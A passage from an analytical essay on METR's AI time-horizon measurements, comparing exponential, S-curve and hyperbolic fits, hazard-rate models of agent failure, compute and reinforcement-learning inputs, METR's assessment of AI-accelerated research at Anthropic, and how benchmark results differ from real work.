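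The very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, which is 7.7 doublings of 4.5 months each. The doubling time over that period would be 5.3 months if the model's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, and 3.4 months if it was 66 hours.

### How the curves compare

METR compared three curves in its original paper, using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would put GPT-4's horizon at about 40 minutes, more than ten times the measured value. A hyperbola curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, and the data up to March 2025 curved upward too little to match it.

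*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) quotes an R² of 0.98 for the exponential, meaning that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But over so many doublings, almost any steadily rising curve gets a high R². If a series with no noise doubled every seven months for five years and then every three months for two years, its growth rate would more than double, yet a single straight line on the logarithmic scale would still get an R² of about 0.96. The R² can therefore rule out linear growth, but it is a poor guide to whether the doubling time has stayed constant. METR's comparison also ends in March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

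METR did not use an S-curve, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing and because an S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from its early part. Ge and colleagues dispute this. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The inflection point is where an S-curve is steepest, and after it each month adds fewer minutes than the last.

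Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But an error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. An 18-minute error is only about 10% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while an 18-second error for GPT-2 is tenfold and adds almost nothing to the total. METR instead fits the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. This makes the logarithmic fit more suitable for a question about growth by constant factors.

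Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were chosen to minimise different errors, the S-curve has an extra parameter, and all the errors come from the same data as the fits. Another of their results shows that the errors are little help in comparing the curves. One of their models, an exponential with additional parameters, can match METR's curve almost exactly when one of those parameters is near zero, yet its error is 2,875, more than eight times METR's. The error is larger than METR's only because Ge and colleagues fitted the model to the agents' passes and failures instead of to the horizons.

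### A product of S-curves

The more interesting part of the paper is an explanation of how growth could look exponential for years and then stop. Ge and colleagues treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, the technique of training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon is then

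h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. As the base model levels off, reasoning takes off, and their product keeps climbing. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves works in a similar way, except that Kurzweil assumes the next technology will always turn up. In this model, growth ends unless it does.

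Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, the product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points lie at equal distances:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each factor grows like eˣ until its own inflection point and is nearly flat afterwards. Multiplying quantities adds their growth rates, so a product of three such factors grows like e³ˣ at first. After the first inflection point it grows roughly like e²ˣ, after the second like eˣ, and after the third it levels off. The doubling time is one and a half times its initial value in the second stage and three times its initial value in the third.

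In this simplified version, growth can only slow down, because all the technologies are already improving at full speed on the first day. In METR's record, however, doubling times got shorter. The fitted model with base and reasoning allows for such a speedup because of the "1 +" in its formula. While γ₂ · r is small, the bracket stays close to 1 and reasoning contributes almost nothing, so growth can speed up when reasoning arrives. The theorem therefore proves that a product of S-curves *can* look exponential and then flatten, but it gives no reason to think that this is happening to AI.

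Data since February 2026 allow a test of both curves. The simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2025, so its ceiling is twice that month's horizon. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling should lie between about 3 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025 but is missing from the paper's data, already had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the old suite, though with a wide interval. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on an enlarged suite. Some of that difference comes from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but even a ceiling 55% higher would be only about 7 hours.

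The forecast from the model with two technologies held up longer. The model puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 before levelling off. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of just under three hours in November 2025, which would grow to about six hours by July 2026 with a doubling time of seven months. By then, in the model, base ability is close to its maximum and reasoning is about halfway to its own, so the horizon can at most roughly double once more, to a ceiling of around 12 hours. The 55% allowance for the enlarged suite would raise that to 18 or 19. Claude Mythos Preview was already around that level in May, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is more than twice as long.

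Both ceilings were therefore too low, but this doesn't refute the general hypothesis. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a forecast. They also said that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going, and perhaps one has occurred. But if any continued growth counts as evidence of another breakthrough, the hypothesis can't be used to predict anything until someone can identify the technologies and their ceilings in advance.

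### Why a high ceiling would not show yet

Suppose a quantity S follows an S-curve with ceiling L, and let E be the exponential that it tracks at the start. For logistic growth,

S = E / (1 + E/L)

and therefore

S/E = 1 − S/L

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At half the ceiling, it is 50% below, a gap of one doubling. The last column of the table shows the ceiling each case would imply if the horizon today is 40 hours.

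| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Ceiling if the horizon is now 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
| 10% | 10% | 400 hours |
| 50% | 50%, or one doubling | 80 hours |
| 90% | 90%, or 3.3 doublings | 44 hours |

METR's intervals are at best about a factor of two in each direction, so a single model's horizon would have to be near half the ceiling before it looked low for an exponential trend. Averaging over several models helps somewhat, but a gap of 2% or even 10% would still be too small to detect. If AI systems are on course to level off at tasks that take a person a working year, the chart would look the same as it does now.

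The same formula shows why METR distrusts fitted ceilings. If the latest horizon is 40 hours and lies 20% below the exponential trend, the ceiling is 200 hours. If it lies 5% below, the ceiling is 800 hours, and if it lies slightly above, no S-curve fits. Adding or dropping a few long tasks can easily shift a horizon estimate by more than the differences between these cases.

A slowdown would also arrive quickly. While an S-curve rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, the exponential it has been tracking grows ninefold, or a little under 3.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a trend can therefore go from showing no obvious slowdown to being a full doubling behind the exponential in just under a year. The record since 2019 rules out low ceilings, such as those implied by Ge and colleagues' curves, but provides almost no evidence about high ones.

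### The argument from an infinite horizon

The exponential may also be too slow. If an AI system could keep any software project going for as long as necessary, finding and repairing its own mistakes, its chance of success wouldn't fall below 50% however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

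A simple model of failure shows how this could come about. Suppose an agent works in steps and has the same chance of getting each one right, with a single uncorrected mistake enough to ruin the task. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is then

n = log(0.5) / log(accuracy per step)

At 99% accuracy per step, n is 69. At 99.5% it is 138, at 99.9% it is 693, and at 100% it is infinite. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially and indefinitely. (Ge and colleagues cite a similar point by Sinha and colleagues, that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can add up to exponential growth in task length.) If the error rate instead falls by a fixed amount each year, it reaches zero on a definite date. The horizon then grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite on that date, because it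 is inversely proportional to the error rate.

The argument depends on whether the rate of uncorrected errors can reach zero. In most fields, the remaining errors get rarer but never disappear, which produces exponential or slower growth. The argument is supported by the fact that an agent can notice and undo its mistakes, so an error doesn't have to be fatal. If a system repairs errors faster than it makes them, longer tasks stop being riskier.

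METR's formula can be used to look for this. A system with an infinite horizon would have a success curve that stops falling as tasks get longer, so the slope β would approach zero. As β fell, the 50% horizon would grow faster than the 80% horizon, because the ratio between them is 2 to the power 1.39/β. METR found that the two horizons follow very similar trends, which suggests that this hasn't happened so far. On this evidence, agents have been getting better at tasks of every length, while long tasks remain harder than short ones by about the same margin.

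Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the horizon would start growing faster than exponentially. That might not happen until the horizon reaches a year or a decade. An infinite horizon would also make little practical difference, because a working life is about 80,000 hours, which is only 11 doublings from a 40-hour week. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, ordinary exponential growth would take the horizon from a week to a working life in a little over three years, though nobody could check this by timing people on tasks that long.

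### One bend, steady acceleration or different tasks

Lee wrote in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact. The change of tasks explains part of it, since the doubling time for models released since 2023 is 34 days shorter on the enlarged suite than on the old one. But growth also speeds up within each suite, so the change of tasks can't explain all of it. On the old suite, the doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. On the enlarged suite, it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Most errors in the human times are also too small to explain these differences, since they moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

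Doubling times that shorten with later starting dates, such as 196, 165 and 109 days, can result from either steady acceleration or a single drop. If the doubling time fell once, at the start of 2024, and then stayed constant, each later starting date would still exclude more of the slow years and give a shorter average. Under steady acceleration, the doubling time for recent models should by now be well below 89 days. The November update's figure of 110 days therefore favours a single drop, although the 89-day and 110-day figures come from different suites and may not cover the same period.

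The horizons of individual models support a bend in 2024, but they also suggest that the 89-day doubling time overstates the pace. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had a horizon of only about 5 or 6 minutes, which is less than one doubling. Then o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, almost three doublings in seven months. A fit that starts in January 2024 begins near the end of the pause and includes the whole rebound. These horizons also lie largely between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, so the pause and the rebound may both result partly from using human time as the scale.

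METR draws its trend through models that set a record when they were released, which could also make growth look a little faster. When measurements are noisy, record holders tend to be good models whose scores were also high by chance. The noise is greatest for the longest horizons, so chance probably raises the recent end of the line more than the early end. This is unlikely to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one, but it is another reason not to read much into the difference between 4.3 months and 3.6.

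Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a second, later bend. METR spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and examined its internal capability index, a score similar to the ECI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the change as sudden. The scores of three unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which rules out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump with the same pace before and after it. Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit that explanation.

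It is less clear how far this applies to AI in general. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration on public benchmarks came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up has to improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier moves at a constant rate.

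METR's chart of public models doesn't yet show a second bend of that size. An index of this kind behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a line 1.9 times as steep corresponds to dividing the doubling time by 1.9. That would shorten the 131 days METR found for models released since 2023 to about 69 days, or 2.3 months. The November estimate was 3.6 months, but it excludes the unreleased models and may include models from before October 2025, which would hide part of any recent change. If the whole frontier has sped up as Anthropic's index has, METR's estimates of doubling times for new models should fall towards two months during 2027.

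## What could make progress compound, and what could slow it

A curve fitted to past time horizons can't show what keeps the growth going. Agents may be making fatal mistakes less and less often, companies may be putting more and more computing power and money into training, or AI may be speeding up the research that leads to better AI. Each of these can produce a steady doubling for a while, but how progress continues after that depends on which of them is driving it.

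### Errors that build up over a task

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest account of why agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

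P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. That is why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice and call it a two-day task.

The horizon is 0.693 divided by the hazard, so halving the hazard doubles the horizon, as in the earlier model of an agent that works in steps. For example, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to a 4.2% chance of failure per hour of human work, and a 32-hour horizon to 2.1%.

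The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR's success curve gives lower success rates on short tasks because both its tails are fatter. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 16-hour horizon, using the earlier illustrative slope of 0.6 for METR's curve. The last column shows a third curve, the Weibull, discussed below.

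| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's success curve | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 14 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 16 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 5 min | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |

The three columns differ by about a factor of two at 80% and by a factor of 17 at 99%, where METR's data aren't enough to tell which is right. The few measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's constant-hazard model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which should give it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's model predicts about three.

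### How much a low bar matters

Marcus's objection that a 50% success rate is a low bar is much stronger if the required rate is 99% rather than 80%. He considers unreliability the key problem of generative AI, and points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. How much unreliability matters depends on the work. A programmer who can check an agent's output in five minutes loses little when half the attempts fail, but an agent that fails that often is useless if its output goes straight to a customer. METR's Thomas Kwa accepts that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating.

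METR's reply that the two trends run parallel rests on the original paper's doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. In Ord's model, halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every threshold, so the doubling times should be this close. A stricter threshold than 50% then delays each milestone by a fixed number of doublings, about 1.6 for 80% and 6.1 for 99%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is six months for 80% and just under two years for 99%. On the Weibull curve in the table, the delay for 99% is about three years.

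The reply is weaker than it looks because METR does not measure the 50% and 80% horizons separately. Kwa explains that the success curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon just because the curve has become flatter. METR's Alexander Barry found that the curve predicts held-out tasks best when all agents share one slope. A shared slope makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two trends must be parallel. Barry's result is some evidence that the slope hasn't changed much, but it provides very little information about success rates above 95%, where there are few failures to learn from. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

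### Does the hazard stay constant?

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard within a year. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model, k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls as the task goes on and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower hazards than older ones, but about the same k.

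A falling hazard implies higher success rates than a constant one on tasks longer than an agent's 50% horizon, and lower rates on shorter tasks. With a k of 0.6, an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as that horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. The 99% horizon, however, is shorter under a falling hazard. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, although METR's type fits the data slightly better. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

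A falling hazard might also mean that agents catch and repair their mistakes, as the argument for an eventually infinite horizon requires. But the same pattern appears if the hazard never falls within any task and some tasks are easier than others.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with an agent half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The overall success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 2.6 hours, 25% at ten hours and 12.5% at twenty. The agent seems to become more dependable on longer tasks, but only because it fails nearly all the long hard ones, so its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, because of this, a curve of success against task length can't rule out that the hazard rises during each task, however precisely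 the curve is measured.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The curve for two successes in a row should therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift is larger if the hazard falls during a task and smaller if it rises. This test works even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

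In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling, so there is no sign of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models on the older suite, the shift was clearly smaller, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an analysis in which the task length for an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the normal horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

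The result is less certain on the enlarged suite. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models had a shift clearly below one doubling. Even a smaller shift need not mean that agents' mistakes compound. Each minute of an eight-hour task may instead be harder for AI than each minute of a one-hour task, from the start. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut off at several lengths to tell these explanations apart, and METR's suite doesn't include such tasks.

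The constant-hazard assumption remains a rule of thumb, mostly because the evidence against it is ambiguous. It explains how a falling error rate lengthens the horizon, but not why the error rate should fall by a constant factor.

### Exponential inputs and diminishing returns

Progress could compound partly because its inputs grow by constant factors. The main inputs are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and algorithmic efficiency (how much performance each operation yields). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. Another Epoch study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives about 13-fold annual growth in "effective compute", or a doubling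 every 3.2 months.

Returns to compute tend to follow a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the error rate by the same percentage. If C is effective compute and the exponent a is a constant,

error rate ∝ C^(−a), and therefore T₅₀ ∝ C^a

If effective compute doubles every 3.2 months and the horizon every seven, the exponent is 3.2/7, or about 0.46, so the horizon grows a little more slowly than the square root of effective compute. The exponent is only a ratio of two trends, but it suggests that a company needs about 4.6 times the effective compute to halve its model's error rate. To halve it again, the company must multiply its effective compute by 4.6 again. The return on each extra dollar shrinks quickly, but multiplying effective compute by the same factor still cuts the error rate by the same proportion. Exponential growth in effective compute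 therefore leads to a steady rise in an ability score such as the ECI and an exponential rise in the horizon.

The growth lasts only as long as the inputs keep multiplying. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency continued to improve at the old rate, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to about 17. If companies added the same amount of compute each year, the doubling time would keep getting longer. The horizon would still grow in both cases, but the line on METR's chart would become less steep.

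Money is the hardest input to keep multiplying. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $6 trillion in ten years, more than Germany's annual output. Revenue has so far grown even faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

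That looks like faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't require either of the two main companies to speed up. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When a small company growing tenfold is added to a large one growing threefold, the total's growth rate rises from about threefold towards tenfold as the smaller company becomes the larger part of the total, but it never exceeds tenfold. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it is the larger part.

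Chips and electricity also limit progress. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Reaching that size would mean training compute growing about 3.7 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, slightly below the historical rate. On these figures, the compute trend could continue almost unchanged until about 2030, but continuing it for another decade would require much larger power projects.

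Marcus compares the belief that exponential progress will continue to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to weigh a trillion pounds by college. He is right that doublings end, but the comparison doesn't show when they will end for AI, because nobody knows AI's equivalent of an adult weight.

### A one-time shift to reinforcement learning

Some of the growth since 2024 may have come from developers shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. In pre-training, which traditionally used nearly all of the compute, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to half. It can do this only once, and after that the compute for reinforcement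 learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by a million. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, reports that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending.

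The timing supports this explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also compared how well several curves fit four measures of capability. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit three of the measures best. On those three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

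The jump is consistent with a one-time shift, while the steeper slope could be temporary or permanent. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within the same few months. Models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and companies used more compute for both training and running models. Companies can increase spending on running models only so far, because they pay again for every task.

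The predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase per year. The prediction could still come true in 2027, its final year, but if growth continues at this rate through that year, something other than the shift must be driving it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most discussed way progress could compound is for better AI models to help researchers find the next improvement sooner. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder.

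Suppose each doubling of the horizon lets researchers work 10% faster, and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling also takes 10% more research than the one before, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays at four months. Progress is then an ordinary exponential, with AI doing more and more of the work just to keep the pace. If each doubling takes 20% more research, progress slows despite the help, and the tenth doubling after the first takes more than nine months. If each doubling takes only 5% more research, it is about 4.5% shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a little over seven years.

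Small differences in these percentages therefore determine whether progress slows down or explodes, and nobody has measured them well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, breaks the feedback into parts in a similar way. The least certain part is how much more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. In its note on the paper, METR (2026) also points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous research, so some disputes about whether it has begun are only about what the term means.

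The economists list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Research could run short of data, or of compute for training, experiments or running AI agents. AI might also become very good at research without becoming much better at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Compute for experiments is probably the most important of these limits. If a company had ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how well research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The same data give opposite answers depending on what counts as a useful experiment. In the paper's basic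 model, labour and compute are substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In its second model, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the leading AI models, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back progress even if AI labour were plentiful.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer another reason why early gains may not last. They compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. A new agent brings a burst of easy improvements, and progress then slows again unless the next agent can make harder ones. For some months, a company with its first good agent would look as if it had permanently sped up.

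AI companies' internal output figures are large but hard to convert into a measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, researchers' output would have more than doubled under every standard economic model it tried. In one such model, where coding was half of the job and the other half hasn't changed, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. AI-written code may well be wordier than human code, which would lower the figure.

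### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on feedback so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Its main finding was that a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure doesn't explain why progress sped up, which METR also tried to find out. According to Zvi, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees.

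METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae reports that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, without AI Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

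Staff at the company told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers rather than doing research on its own, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. The survey estimates were much higher than the index. In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had estimated with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Even if the estimate of 12 is right, much of the gain in individual productivity is lost before it becomes faster progress.

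The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. This can be true even though METR rules out faster growth in training compute, because a company can also add staff, run more experiments or buy more data. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. AI assistance is also partly an input, since a company that runs thousands of agents has to pay for the chips they run on. To the extent that the speed-up depends on such spending, it will last only while the spending grows.

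Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the assessment. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

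That defence is reasonable, but the 80% figure is still an expert judgment that outsiders cannot reproduce. The 1.9 figure is better supported because it rests on benchmark scores. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its current view. The report, reprinted in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. This matters more for the future than the size of the speed-up so far.

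### Which curve to expect

The time horizon grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant factor at regular intervals, but it follows an S-curve if some errors can't be removed, for instance because instructions are ambiguous. If the removable part of the error rate halves at regular intervals and the rest stays fixed, the horizon follows the logistic formula exactly, with a ceiling of 0.693 divided by the fixed part. One unavoidable fatal error per 1,000 hours of human work would cap the horizon at 693 hours, which is too high to show in METR's data yet.

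If progress comes from growing inputs, it should stay exponential for as long as money, chips and power can keep multiplying, and doubling times should lengthen after that. Shifting compute to reinforcement learning should shorten doubling times for a while, before they return to their earlier length. Of these three mechanisms, only AI's help with AI research would keep growth faster than exponential, and only if that help increases faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

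METR summarises Anthropic's index as a single bend followed by a steeper straight line, which is compatible with all of these except an error floor. Showing that the feedback sustains itself would require a slope that keeps getting steeper while spending on chips and staff grows no faster than before.

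## Whether test results carry over to real work

METR measured its time-horizon trend mainly on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs also include open-ended tasks, where the goal, the context or the standard of success is partly unclear and somebody has to use judgment. If agents improve equally fast at both, their performance on real work may lag behind their test results but will follow the same trend. If they improve more slowly at open-ended tasks, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to most jobs.

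Test results have been misleading before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that by 2018, language models were outscoring people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR has published a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique. In METR's tasks, a program scores every answer, so the answer has to fit a set format and the agent rarely has to make value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent can often repair what it breaks in a test environment and carry on, but it can't undo the deletion of a customer's records.

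Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Workers also know things that no one has written down, such as why a colleague built a program in an odd way. METR's tasks need little of this background because the instructions have to be enough for a contractor who has never seen the project.

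The choice of tasks could also make progress look faster than it is. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks that models won't be able to do for a decade are therefore rare in the suite, though they may be common in a job.

Time horizons vary widely even among tasks done on a computer. The same note reports that they are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That is a gap of five to seven doublings, which METR attributes partly to the agents' poor perception.

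### When people judge the code

To find out how much automatic scoring matters, METR had people judge agents' work as a whole. The agents did worse than on automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be badly documented, hard to maintain or written in a style the rest of the project doesn't use.

METR then studied SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects that uses the projects' own tests for scoring. It announced the study in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The result, which came in 2026, was that maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests.

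A loss of quality on this scale would greatly shorten the time horizon. The agent in the earlier example has a one-hour horizon and a slope β of 0.6. If maintainers rejected a quarter of its passing work at every task length, its horizon for acceptable work would be 27 minutes. If they rejected half, the horizon would be less than a minute, because the agent passes only 97% of one-minute tasks and half of 97% is below 50%. Maintainers presumably reject fewer trivial fixes than long pieces of work, so the real effect should be smaller.

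METR accounts for the difference in its risk assessments. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that agents rarely perform as well in the real world as on benchmarks, and it treated the benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

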